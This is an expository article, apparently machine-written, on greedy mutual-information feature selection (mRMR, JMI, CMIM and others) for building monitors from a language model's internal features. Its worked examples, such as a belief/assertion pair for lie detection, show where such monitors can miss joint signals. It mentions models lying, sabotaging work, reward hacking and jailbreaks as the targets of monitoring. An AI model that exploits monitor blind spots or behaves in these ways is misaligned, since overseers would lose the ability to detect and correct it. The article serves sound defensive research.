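# Greedy mutual-information selection of internal features for monitoring AI models, and the signals it can miss

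## Internal features, monitors and the measurement of information

Feature selection means choosing, from a large pool of measured variables, a few that together predict some property of interest. One family of methods scores the variables by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. These methods choose greedily, taking the best-scoring variable first and then repeatedly adding the best addition to the set, without revisiting earlier choices. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a newer source of variables. They compute thousands of internal numbers for every word they process, and a developer can read those numbers directly to try to catch a model lying, cheating or helping with a cyberattack.

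The alternative is to read what the model writes, but this may be becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as newer models solve more tasks without writing out the steps.

### What can be read from a model's internals

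A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. Any number that the model computes while processing an input is an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call these lists of activations opaque to human readers and train a second model to translate them into prose. Feature selection needs simpler, separate signals, each a single number that an engineer can compare across inputs. A feature is any such signal, whether it comes from a neuron, a sparse autoencoder or a probe.

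A neuron is a unit in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that outputs one number per token. The model already computes these numbers, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. For years, though, most interpretability researchers thought neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same one.

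Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo the folding. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the usual formula:

z = σ(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

Here x is the list of the model's d activations and z is the list of m features, where m is often far larger than d. The weights W and the offsets b₁ and b₂ come from training, and σ keeps every feature at zero or above. The SAE learns to reconstruct x from z while keeping most of z at zero. For example, the SAEs in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) have 82,944 features, of which 64, or about one in 1,300, can be active on any one token.

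Several recent studies have renewed the argument for using plain neurons as features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined an open Qwen model and concluded that most of its neurons have either one role or one dominant role, though some have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. There are many thousands of features to select from, whether they are neurons or SAE features. The choice between them still matters somewhat for selection, because a neuron with two roles is ambiguous by itself, and it may take a second feature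 to tell the roles apart.

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations to predict a property. The simplest kind multiplies each activation in a token's list by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages these sums over all tokens. Its output is a single number, so it can also serve as a feature.

A monitor uses features like these to make a decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores the user's prompt, and if the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues its answer. A variant uses two thresholds and sends the uncertain cases between them to a second language model. In the paper's tests, this combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language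 model alone and used the language model on only 8% of inputs, though the error bars were wide. The work informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. Other monitors track the model's own behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when an AI agent is gaming its reward instead of doing the task.

A detector can be built without labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Mutual-information methods, like those classifiers, need a label for every example. The label, written Y, is the property to be predicted,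 such as whether an answer is a lie.

### Why a small set

Cutting a list of plain neurons from thousands to twenty does little to reduce the cost of monitoring, because probes are already cheap. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every conversation with a comparably capable language model could double the bill, whereas their probes cost over 10,000 times less than language-model classifiers. The probes are cheaper because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

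SAE features, by contrast, require extra computation. If a layer has 4,096 activations, computing all 82,944 features takes about 340 million multiplications per token, while computing 25 chosen features takes about 100,000. However, in the SAEs just mentioned, a feature counts as active only if it ranks among the 64 largest, so its exact value depends on all the others. A monitor that computes only the 25 chosen features therefore has to approximate their values.

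A better argument for selecting few features is that people can inspect them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) presents a method that selects SAE features and uses them to steer a model away from jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past its refusals. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the method needed so few features that the researchers could examine every one. They found that jailbreak wording suppressed many of the selected features, which suggested that such prompts often work by suppressing signals that the plain harmful request would have triggered. That pattern would be hard to find by reading through tens of thousands of features. The researchers also acknowledge that using individual features to explain behaviour remains difficult, so inspecting even a short list may not succeed.

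A classifier can also overfit, learning accidents of its training examples and failing on new ones. Vergara and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, list better performance on unseen data among the main aims of feature selection. Monitors are at risk because a linear classifier with more adjustable weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, and confirmed cases of a model lying or sabotaging its work may number only in the dozens. The problem can fade with plentiful data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on whole lists of activations and saw little or no overfitting on validation data. Their probes failed because the prompts in real use were much longer than those in training.

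Selecting features from few examples can produce false matches. If 82,944 features were fair coin flips, about 81 of them would match the labels of ten examples perfectly by chance. Real SAE features are mostly zero and do not behave like coins, but the calculation shows how easily a large pool yields false matches.

### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

Choosing well requires a measure of what a feature contributes. Information theory starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a variable before anyone observes it:

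H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and entropy is measured in bits. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is positive in 1% of cases has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Even a feature that predicts rare misbehaviour perfectly therefore has a low score in absolute terms.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after one observes X. Mutual information is the reduction:

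I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The mutual information I(X; Y) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It detects relationships of any shape, including curved ones that an ordinary correlation coefficient can miss. When X is a single feature and Y is the label, I(X; Y) is the feature's relevance.

A monitor that already has one feature gains from a second only what the first did not supply. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures this. It is the mutual information between X₂ and Y, computed separately for each value of X₁ and then averaged:

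I(X₂; Y | X₁) = H(Y | X₁) − H(Y | X₁, X₂)

Adding the two reductions in uncertainty gives the chain rule:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

The two H(Y | X₁) terms have opposite signs, so they cancel. The rule extends to any number of features, with each one scored conditional on all the features before it.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives an example that shows why the condition matters. A label is positive half the time, and two features each agree with it in 90% of cases, so each has a relevance of 0.531 bits. If the second feature duplicates the first, it adds 0 bits. If the two make their errors independently, it adds 0.211 bits, for a total of 0.742. Relevance alone cannot distinguish these cases because it is the same in both.

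### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The total I(X₁, X₂; Y) leaves open how the two features divide the work. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting it into four parts, in what researchers now call the partial information decomposition:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Red + Syn

Unq₁ is the unique information about the label that X₁ gives and X₂ does not, and Unq₂ is the reverse. Red is the redundant information, which either feature gives by itself. Syn is the synergistic information, which the two features give only together.

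Observed by itself, a feature supplies its unique part and the redundant part:

I(X₁; Y) = Unq₁ + Red

The same holds for X₂, whose relevance is Unq₂ + Red. Subtract that from the total, and the chain rule gives what X₁ adds when X₂ is already in hand:

I(X₁; Y | X₂) = Unq₁ + Syn

So relevance includes redundant information and excludes synergy, while CMI does the opposite. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) conclude from this in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* that forward selection, which adds the best-scoring feature at each step, should score each candidate by its CMI with the label given the selected set S. This score includes the candidate's synergy with features already in S, but not with features that haven't been selected.

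The word "redundancy" needs some care here. In feature selection it commonly means I(X₁; X₂), the overlap between a candidate and a selected feature with the label left out of account. Two features that both respond to the length of a prompt overlap heavily, yet they may share nothing about whether the answer is a lie. A further quantity, conditional redundancy, is the overlap that remains among examples with the same label, I(X₁; X₂ | Y). Van Santen and colleagues give the identity that ties these overlaps to the decomposition:

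Red − Syn = I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | Y)

Standard information theory therefore determines only the difference between redundant information and synergy, so measuring either one requires a separate definition. For a label that is positive only when two fair coins both land heads, the redundant information ranges from 0 to 0.311 bits across the measures Van Santen and colleagues compare. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on the best, and some properties researchers want from a measure are incompatible with each other.

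### Two coins and the question for greedy selection

One case is not in dispute. Two fair coins are tossed, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Whether the first coin lands heads or tails, the odds on the label remain even, so I(X₁; Y) = 0. By symmetry, I(X₂; Y) = 0. The two coins together determine the label, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1. By the chain rule, this total is the sum of 0 bits from whichever coin is seen first and 1 bit from the other. Each coin's mutual information with the label is the sum of its unique and redundant parts. Since that sum is zero, any decomposition without negative parts must assign the whole bit to synergy.

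Forward selection, however, scores candidates individually. At the first step, each coin has 0 bits of relevance, the same as a distractor (a feature with no information about the label, either alone or in combination). A search over whole sets would find the pair, but N features have 2ᴺ subsets, and a pool of 82,944 features contains about 4 × 10⁴² sets of ten. Vergara and Estévez trace the greedy alternative to Battiti, who proposed it to avoid searching so many subsets. Selection with criteria such as mRMR and JMI is also stepwise.

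Forward selection chooses one feature at a time, which raises the question of whether it can leave out features that are informative only jointly. For example, two features X₁ and X₂ outside the selected set S might each add no information about Y, so that I(X₁; Y | S) = 0 and I(X₂; Y | S) = 0, while the pair adds some, so that I(X₁, X₂; Y | S) > 0.

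## How the greedy criteria score a candidate feature

### Forward selection and its stopping rule

Forward selection starts with an empty set S and a pool of candidates. It scores every candidate, moves the highest-scoring one into S, and scores the rest again, because what a candidate adds depends on what S already contains. At the first step S is empty, so the score is just the candidate's relevance. *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (Macedo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) notes that all the criteria it compares therefore pick the same first feature. Their choices can differ from the second pick on.

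The loop also needs a stopping rule. Often the developer fixes the number of features in advance. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) gives a rule with a theoretical basis, under which selection stops once I(X; Y | S) = 0 for every remaining candidate X. Estimates from real data are rarely exactly zero, so the rule needs a tolerance. It also tests candidates individually, so it can stop while a pair of them would still add information about Y. A sounder test would compare H(Y | S) with the uncertainty about Y that remains when all the features are known, but Macedo and colleagues point out that this requires evaluating all the candidates at once, which forward selection never does.

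The search can delete a candidate X if S determines it completely, so that H(X | S) = 0, because X will then add nothing at any later step. A candidate that S does not completely determine may add nothing now but become informative after a later addition, as the second coin does once the first is in S. Macedo and colleagues keep such candidates in the pool.

### From the likelihood of the labels to an ideal score

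By 2011 researchers had proposed at least 17 scoring criteria, most of them assembled by hand from terms for relevance and redundancy. Brown and colleagues instead derived a score from a standard statistical objective, the conditional likelihood of the labels.

Suppose a classifier assigns probability q(y | s) to label y when the selected features have values s. Over N training examples, its average log-likelihood is

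ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | sᵢ)

A higher ℓ means that the classifier gave more probability to the labels that actually occurred. Let U stand for all the unselected features, and p for the true probabilities. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by p(y | s), and then by p(y | s, u), splits the objective into three parts. With many examples,

−ℓ ≈ E[ log( p(y | s) / q(y | s) ) ] + I(U; Y | S) + H(Y | S, U)

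The first part measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the best ones obtainable from S. The second is the information about the label that the selection leaves out, and it is the only part that depends purely on the choice of features. The third is the uncertainty that remains even when every feature is known, so no selection can change it.

By the chain rule, I(S; Y) and I(U; Y | S) add up to the information in the whole pool, which is fixed. Making the leftover part small is therefore the same as making I(S; Y) large. Moving one candidate X from U to S reduces the leftover by exactly I(X; Y | S), so the best single addition is the candidate with the highest

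J(X) = I(X; Y | S)

This is the ideal score for a single forward step. It is the conditional mutual information that Wollstadt and colleagues also recommend, derived here from the likelihood. A greedy search can still miss the best set, even with perfect knowledge of J.

The derivation assumes that one can pick the features first and build the classifier afterwards, which Brown and colleagues call the filter assumption. But a simple classifier may be unable to use the information in the chosen features, or may need a feature that adds no information about the target beyond the others. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (Beraha, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the second problem. Let X₂ = e^X₁ and let the target be aX₁ + bX₂. Either feature determines the other, so once one is in S, the other has a score of zero, but a linear model needs both. Many probes are linear,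 so this is a limitation for monitors.

For a classifier with no such restriction, Beraha and colleagues prove that the leftover information limits the damage. If |Y| never exceeds B, and σ² is the lowest mean squared error achievable with all the features, then the lowest error achievable with S alone is at most

σ² + 2B² I(U; Y | S)

with the information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a label coded as 0 or 1, leaving out 0.01 nats raises the squared error by no more than 0.02. They turn bounds of this type into a stopping condition, in which the developer sets a tolerable increase in error instead of a number of features.

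A feature that gives more information about the label can still produce more errors. Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister (2014), in *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information*, describe a balanced label and two binary features. The first is right on all positive examples and half of the negative ones, which gives 0.311 bits and an error rate of 25%. The second is right on 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, which gives slightly less information, 0.296 bits, but an error rate of 20%.

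The disagreement between mutual information and error rate can be useful when one label is rare. In another of their examples, one class makes up 10% of cases. A feature that identifies half of that class with no false alarms has an error rate of 5%. A feature that identifies all of it but raises a false alarm on 20% of the other cases has an error rate of 18%. The second feature has the higher mutual information, at 0.206 bits against 0.186. If the rare class is misbehaviour, many developers would also prefer the second feature, at least for a first-stage monitor whose alarms go to a second check.

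### Relevance, redundancy and conditional redundancy

The ideal score does not mention redundancy, but it contains it. The chain rule gives two ways to write what X tells about S and Y together:

I(X; S, Y) = I(X; S) + I(X; Y | S) = I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

Rearranging yields the expansion on which all the practical criteria draw:

I(X; Y | S) = I(X; Y) − I(X; S) + I(X; S | Y)

The terms on the right are relevance, redundancy and conditional redundancy. Relevance raises a candidate's score, and redundancy, its overlap with S, lowers it. Conditional redundancy is added, which offsets some or all of that reduction.

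The score includes the third term because features often overlap for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, two features may both respond to prompt length. If lies and honest answers follow prompts of similar length, these features overlap about as much within each group as they do overall. The second and third terms then nearly cancel, so the overlap barely lowers the candidate's score. Brown and colleagues conclude more generally that correlated features can be worth including together when their correlation within classes is stronger than their correlation overall. In that case the third term outweighs the second and, by the identity from Van Santen and colleagues, synergy exceeds redundant information.

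### Why the ideal score cannot be estimated

Computing I(X; Y | S) requires the joint probabilities of the candidate, the label and every feature in S. Fleuret (2004), in *Fast Binary Feature Selection with Conditional Mutual Information*, counts 2ᴷ⁺¹ probabilities for K binary features and a binary label. Ten features need 2,048 probabilities, and 25 need about 67 million. Activations are not binary, so the number grows even faster. If a developer sorts each feature's values into ten bins, four features have 10,000 possible combinations.

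As S grows, nearly every example ends up with a unique combination of values. Each combination then appears with only one label, so S seems to explain the label perfectly, the estimate of H(Y | S) falls to zero, and every remaining candidate scores zero. Brown and colleagues observed this on a handwriting dataset with 6,000 training examples. After they had selected 13 features using the direct estimate of the ideal score, all the others looked equally irrelevant.

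The common solution is to compare the candidate with each feature in S separately. Each comparison involves only three variables (the candidate, one selected feature and the label), so its probabilities are much easier to estimate. Updating also takes little computation, because when a feature is added to S, each remaining candidate needs to be compared only with that feature. Choosing 25 features from a pool of 82,944 takes about two million comparisons, whereas comparing every pair in the pool would take 3.4 billion.

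### The approximations and their assumptions

Six criteria cover the main ways of combining these comparisons. In the formulas below, Xⱼ is a feature already in S, sums are over all features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S.

CIFE (conditional infomax feature extraction) follows most directly from the ideal score. Brown and colleagues assume that, once the candidate's value is known, the selected features are independent of one another, and that this also holds among examples with the same label. Entropies involving the whole of S then break up into sums over its members. After dropping the terms that are the same for every candidate, one obtains

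J(X) = I(X; Y) − Σ I(X; Xⱼ) + Σ I(X; Xⱼ | Y)

This is the three-term expansion with S replaced by its members taken individually.

MIFS (mutual information feature selection), which Battiti proposed in 1994, lacks the last sum:

J(X) = I(X; Y) − β Σ I(X; Xⱼ)

Leaving out the term for overlap between features among examples with the same label also assumes that any two features are independent among those examples. The developer sets the weight β. Battiti found that β = 1 often worked best, but had no strong theory to explain why. Brown and colleagues interpret a smaller β as a stronger belief that the features are independent overall, so that any overlap measured between them is noise.

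Ranking by relevance, also known as mutual information maximisation or MIM, takes that belief to its limit and sets β to zero:

J(X) = I(X; Y)

It assumes that features are pairwise independent, both overall and within each class, and it never penalises a duplicate.

mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) sets β to 1/|S|, so that the penalty is an average instead of a sum:

J(X) = I(X; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(X; Xⱼ)

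Like MIFS, mRMR has no conditional redundancy term and assumes that features are independent within each class. The weight on each overlap shrinks as the selected set S grows, which Brown and colleagues interpret as an increasingly strong assumption that features are independent overall.

JMI (joint mutual information) comes from Yang and Moody, in *Data Visualization and Feature Selection*. They wanted to avoid two weaknesses of ranking: it cannot separate inputs that have equal relevance, and it keeps inputs that are functions of other inputs. The criterion pairs the candidate with each selected feature and adds up what the pairs tell about the label:

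J(X) = Σ I(X, Xⱼ; Y)

The chain rule splits each term into I(Xⱼ; Y), which is the same for every candidate, and I(X; Y | Xⱼ). Removing the constant part, expanding the rest and dividing by |S| leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

J(X) = I(X; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ [ I(X; Xⱼ) − I(X; Xⱼ | Y) ]

JMI is thus mRMR with the conditional redundancy term added back. Equivalently, it averages the information the candidate adds to each selected feature.

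CMIM (conditional mutual information maximisation), Fleuret's criterion, replaces the average with the worst case:

J(X) = min I(X; Y | Xⱼ) = I(X; Y) − max [ I(X; Xⱼ) − I(X; Xⱼ | Y) ]

A candidate scores well only if it adds information to every feature in S. Its score is a minimum over those features, so it can only fall as S grows, and the search can skip any candidate whose old score is below the best current one. With this shortcut, Fleuret selected 50 of about 44,000 binary features in a tenth of a second, using 500 examples and a 2004 desktop computer.

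According to a 2007 erratum, the published CMIM algorithm differs from its definition. The algorithm scores a candidate as the smaller of the value given by the formula above and the candidate's own relevance. Conditional redundancy can therefore cancel a penalty but never raise the score above the candidate's relevance. A developer who needs scores to exceed relevance should check which version a software package contains.

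The first five criteria fit one template, I(X; Y) − β Σ I(X; Xⱼ) + γ Σ I(X; Xⱼ | Y), with different weights β and γ. CMIM does not fit this template, and Vergara and Estévez count it among the criteria that could not be derived from Brown and colleagues' framework. Like the other five, it compares the candidate with one feature at a time.

| Criterion | β | γ | Keeps conditional redundancy? | Divides penalties by the size of S? |
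|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (MIM) | 0 | 0 | No | No penalty |
| MIFS | set by developer, often 1 | 0 | No | No |
| mRMR | 1/\|S\| | 0 | No | Yes |
| CIFE | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| JMI | 1/\|S\| | 1/\|S\| | Yes | Yes |
| CMIM | – | – | Yes | No, uses the largest penalty |

### A redundant copy

A small example illustrates the penalty. The label is positive half the time. X₁ matches it in 90% of cases, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. X₃ matches the label in 80% of cases, but its errors are independent of X₁'s errors given the label. The relevances of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 0.531, 0.531 and 0.278 bits.

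X₁ and X₂ tie at the first step. Suppose the search selects X₁. Ranking by relevance alone would then select X₂, which adds nothing because it is a copy of X₁. mRMR subtracts each candidate's overlap with X₁ from its relevance. A balanced binary feature shares 1 bit with its copy, so X₂ scores 0.531 − 1 = −0.469. X₃ agrees with X₁ in 74% of cases, an overlap of 0.173 bits, so it scores 0.278 − 0.173 = 0.105, and mRMR correctly selects it.

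For X₃, the mRMR score equals the ideal score because X₁ and X₃ are independent given the label, so the conditional redundancy that mRMR omits is zero. For X₂, the scores differ because the copy makes the same errors as X₁, so the two features still share 0.469 bits among examples with the same label. Adding this back to the mRMR score gives zero, the ideal score for a copy. JMI, CIFE and CMIM all give the ideal scores at this step because S has only one member, so no approximation is needed.

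The best classifier using X₁ alone has an average log loss of 0.469 bits per example. Adding the copy doesn't change the loss, while adding X₃ lowers it to 0.364 bits.

The approximations begin to differ at the third step. Let X₄ be another feature that matches the label in 80% of cases, with errors independent of all the other features given the label. S now contains X₁ and X₃, and the choice is between the copy X₂ and X₄.

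| Criterion | Copy X₂ | New feature X₄ | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | 0 | 0.085 | X₄ |
| Ranking (MIM) | 0.531 | 0.278 | X₂ |
| MIFS (β = 1) | −0.642 | 0.009 | X₄ |
| mRMR | −0.056 | 0.144 | X₄ |
| CIFE | −0.173 | 0.009 | X₄ |
| JMI | 0.179 | 0.144 | X₂ |
| CMIM | 0 | 0.105 | X₄ |

MIFS and CIFE pick the right feature, X₄, but reduce its score almost to zero. X₁ and X₃ both carry information about the label, so X₄ shares some of the same information with both. Both criteria sum X₄'s overlap with each selected feature, which subtracts that shared part twice. Macedo and colleagues call this overscaled redundancy, and it gets worse as S grows. A further feature of the same quality, X₅, would still improve the prediction after X₁, X₃ and X₄, but it would score −0.086, so a search that stopped when scores reached zero would end too early.

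Averaging has the opposite fault: it understates a candidate's overlap with the whole of S, which is at least as large as its overlap with any one member. Under JMI, the copy adds nothing to X₁ but adds 0.358 bits to X₃, for an average of 0.179. The new feature adds 0.105 bits to X₁ and 0.182 to X₃, for an average of 0.144. JMI therefore selects an exact duplicate as its third feature. mRMR selects the copy later because its penalty for copies is too large at first. If the supply of independent 80% features continues, mRMR selects four of them after X₁ and then the copy, which scores 0.192 against 0.167 for another new feature.

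CMIM avoids the problem because a single exact match in S brings a copy's score to zero. With the other criteria, a developer can delete any candidate that a selected feature determines completely, which is safe for the reason Macedo and colleagues give. This removes exact copies, but the averaging criteria can still score near-copies too high. The example is artificial, and a strong feature with an exact copy is a hard case for criteria that average. On real data, Brown and colleagues found that JMI gave the best balance of accuracy and stability, and they recommend it overall.

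### Is mRMR equal to the ideal score?

In the 2005 paper that introduced mRMR, Peng and colleagues claimed that the criterion is equivalent to the ideal score. Brown and colleagues reject this claim because mRMR omits conditional redundancy and is therefore exact only under restrictive assumptions. The redundant copy shows that the two scores can differ, since mRMR gives it −0.469 at the second step and conditional mutual information is never negative. The weaker claim that both scores choose the same features is also false, because mRMR eventually chooses the copy over a feature that adds information.

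Naghibi and colleagues partly justify mRMR by deriving it from the chain rule. The chain rule holds for any order of the features, so one can average it over all orders. Keeping only the terms with at most two features gives JMI, including the division by the number of features. Dropping conditional redundancy as well gives mRMR. The division therefore has a justification beyond keeping the penalties from growing too large, but mRMR is still an approximation that discards every higher-order term.

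They also prove that no consistent set of independence assumptions makes mRMR or MIFS a true mutual information for any number of features, except the trivial set under which both reduce to ranking. This is because when features overlap with each other but are independent of the label, both formulas give the set a negative value, which mutual information cannot have.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2016), in *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection*, find a deeper conflict that also affects CIFE, JMI and CMIM. These criteria assume that the selected features are independent given the candidate, and also given the candidate and the label together. If the selected features depend on the label directly, they will usually still be correlated through the label when only the candidate is known. Both conditions can hold if the label affects the selected features only through the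 candidate, but such a candidate would be more informative than all of S, so forward selection would have chosen it first. The assumptions are therefore best understood as a list of what each formula ignores, rather than a description of a kind of dataset on which it would be exactly right.

### Rare labels and silent features

When a monitor's positive cases are rare, the redundancy penalty in MIFS and mRMR can outweigh relevance. Relevance cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is only 0.08 bits when 1% of cases are positive, but the penalty ignores the label and has no such limit. If two features share 0.2 bits because both respond to prompt length, the penalty is larger than the relevance of even a perfect detector, and the search will favour features for being different from S instead of for being informative. JMI and CMIM avoid this problem because their scores are built from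 I(X; Y | Xⱼ), which always lies between zero and the entropy of the label. Balancing the training examples raises the limit on relevance to 1 bit and reduces the distortion in mRMR, but does not remove it.

Naghibi and colleagues also warn that a feature that never changes has no relevance and no overlap with other features, so it scores zero and can outrank an informative feature with a negative score. After X₁ is selected, mRMR gives a constant 0 and the copy −0.469, which does no harm. But after X₁, X₃ and X₄ are selected, both MIFS and CIFE rank a constant above X₅, even though X₅ would have helped. SAE features are mostly inactive, and many may never activate in a small training set, which would make them constant. Naghibi and colleagues advise removing constant features before the search begins.

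## How information carried jointly is dropped

Greedy selection can lose joint information for several reasons. mRMR and MIFS penalise a candidate for overlapping with features already selected, even when that overlap makes it useful. When no single feature helps if added alone, even the ideal score is zero for every candidate. The practical criteria compare features only in pairs, so they miss information that appears only when three features are read together. JMI and CMIM can also undervalue a feature that is informative when paired with one selected feature but not with the others.

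### A penalty with nothing to offset it

Suppose one feature encodes whether a model believes a statement, and another encodes whether it asserts the statement. A lie is a mismatch between the two. The model believes half of the statements it discusses, and it lies in 5% of cases, equally often whether or not it believes the statement. Real features for belief and assertion, if a model has them, would be noisier than in this constructed example.

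Knowing only the belief or only the assertion leaves the chance of a lie at 5%, so each feature alone has 0 bits of relevance. Together they determine the label, so the pair's relevance equals the label's full entropy, 0.286 bits.

Now let S contain the belief feature. The assertion agrees with the belief in 95% of cases, which is an overlap of 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. mRMR subtracts this from a relevance of zero:

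J(assertion) = 0 − 0.714 = −0.714

A distractor is pure noise, with no relevance to the label and no overlap with the features already selected, so it scores 0. mRMR therefore ranks it above the one feature that would complete the detector.

The ideal score also includes conditional redundancy. Among honest answers, the assertion always equals the belief, and among lies it is always the opposite. Within either group, one feature determines the other, so they share a full bit:

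I(assertion; Y | belief) = 0 − 0.714 + 1 = 0.286

Later steps do not correct the mistake. mRMR averages its penalty over S, so after nine distractors have joined the belief feature, the assertion's score rises to −0.071. This is still negative, and mRMR would add every distractor in the pool before the assertion. MIFS with β = 1 does not average its penalty, so the assertion's score stays at −0.714.

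The penalty grows as lies become rarer, because belief and assertion then agree more often.

| Share of lies | Information in the pair | mRMR score of the assertion | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.722 | −0.278 | 0.722 |
| 5% | 0.286 | −0.714 | 0.286 |
| 1% | 0.081 | −0.919 | 0.081 |

Balancing the training set so that half of the examples are lies removes the penalty. But the assertion then only ties with the distractors at a score of 0, even though it would add a full bit of information.

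JMI, CIFE and CMIM all give the assertion its ideal score of 0.286 when S contains one feature. The exception is the version of CMIM that caps a candidate's score at its relevance, which ranks the assertion equal to a distractor.

Macedo and colleagues constructed a continuous case with a much larger penalty. U and V are independent standard normal variables, and the label is 1 when U + 200V is at least zero. V almost determines the label by itself, but it is not in the pool. The pool contains U, which has almost no relevance, and U − 0.01V, which looks like a slightly noisy copy of U. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.01V, which reveals V. The pool also contains a coin flip and a feature that records only the sign of U.

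Every criterion selects U first. mRMR then scores U − 0.01V at −6.64 bits, the sign of U at −1, and the coin flip at 0, so it picks the coin flip second and U − 0.01V last. mRMR omits the conditional redundancy, which is 7.64 bits for U − 0.01V. Including it raises that feature's score to 1 bit, the highest possible. Even the best classifier is wrong 49.8% of the time with mRMR's first two features, but it is never wrong with U and U − 0.01V.

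Ranking by relevance alone chose the right second feature here, but only because that feature's tiny relevance was slightly higher than the sign feature's.

mRMR can fail even when the useful features are not near-copies. Macedo and colleagues raised the multiplier step by step from 0.01, adjusting the label so that U revealed as little as possible but was still chosen first. mRMR kept choosing the coin flip second until the multiplier passed 2.115. Just below that value, the two useful features share only about 0.15 bits, but the error rate after two picks is above 30%.

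### Noise-cancelling features

Overlap also misleads mRMR when one feature measures a disturbance in another. Suppose the label Y is a graded score for how deceptive an answer is, and D is a nuisance such as prompt length. Y and D are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The pool contains two features:

X₁ = Y + D + noise, where the noise has variance 0.01

X₂ = D

X₂ says nothing about deception, but subtracting it from X₁ leaves Y almost clean. For normal variables, mutual information is half the logarithm of the factor by which knowing one variable reduces the variance of the other, so the terms are easy to calculate:

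I(X₁; Y) = ½ log₂(2.01 / 1.01) = 0.50

I(X₁; X₂) = ½ log₂(2.01 / 1.01) = 0.50

I(X₁; X₂ | Y) = ½ log₂(1.01 / 0.01) = 3.33

The search selects X₁ first. mRMR then scores X₂ at 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, again below a distractor. The ideal score for X₂ is 0 − 0.50 + 3.33 = 2.83 bits, more than five times what X₁ gives by itself. The best estimate of Y from X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 0.50, and adding X₂ reduces it to 0.01.

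A stronger disturbance makes X₂ more valuable, but it also increases the penalty. If the variance of D rises from 1 to 4, the information X₂ adds goes up to 3.17 bits, while its mRMR score falls to −1.16.

Wollstadt and colleagues simulated the same arrangement with a curved relationship between the signal and the label, and found that X₂'s contribution was purely synergistic. Their practical example is a recording of brain activity that also picks up the heartbeat. A separate heart recording may contain no information about the brain signal, but it lets a researcher remove the interference.

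Another of their examples has two equally common classes. The average of X₁ differs between the classes, while X₂ has the same distribution in both, so X₂ has no relevance. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of −0.89. For the parameters they used, the best classifier has an error rate of 5.7% with X₁ alone and 0.02% with both features. X₂ has no relevance to offset its overlap with X₁, so mRMR would score it below zero.

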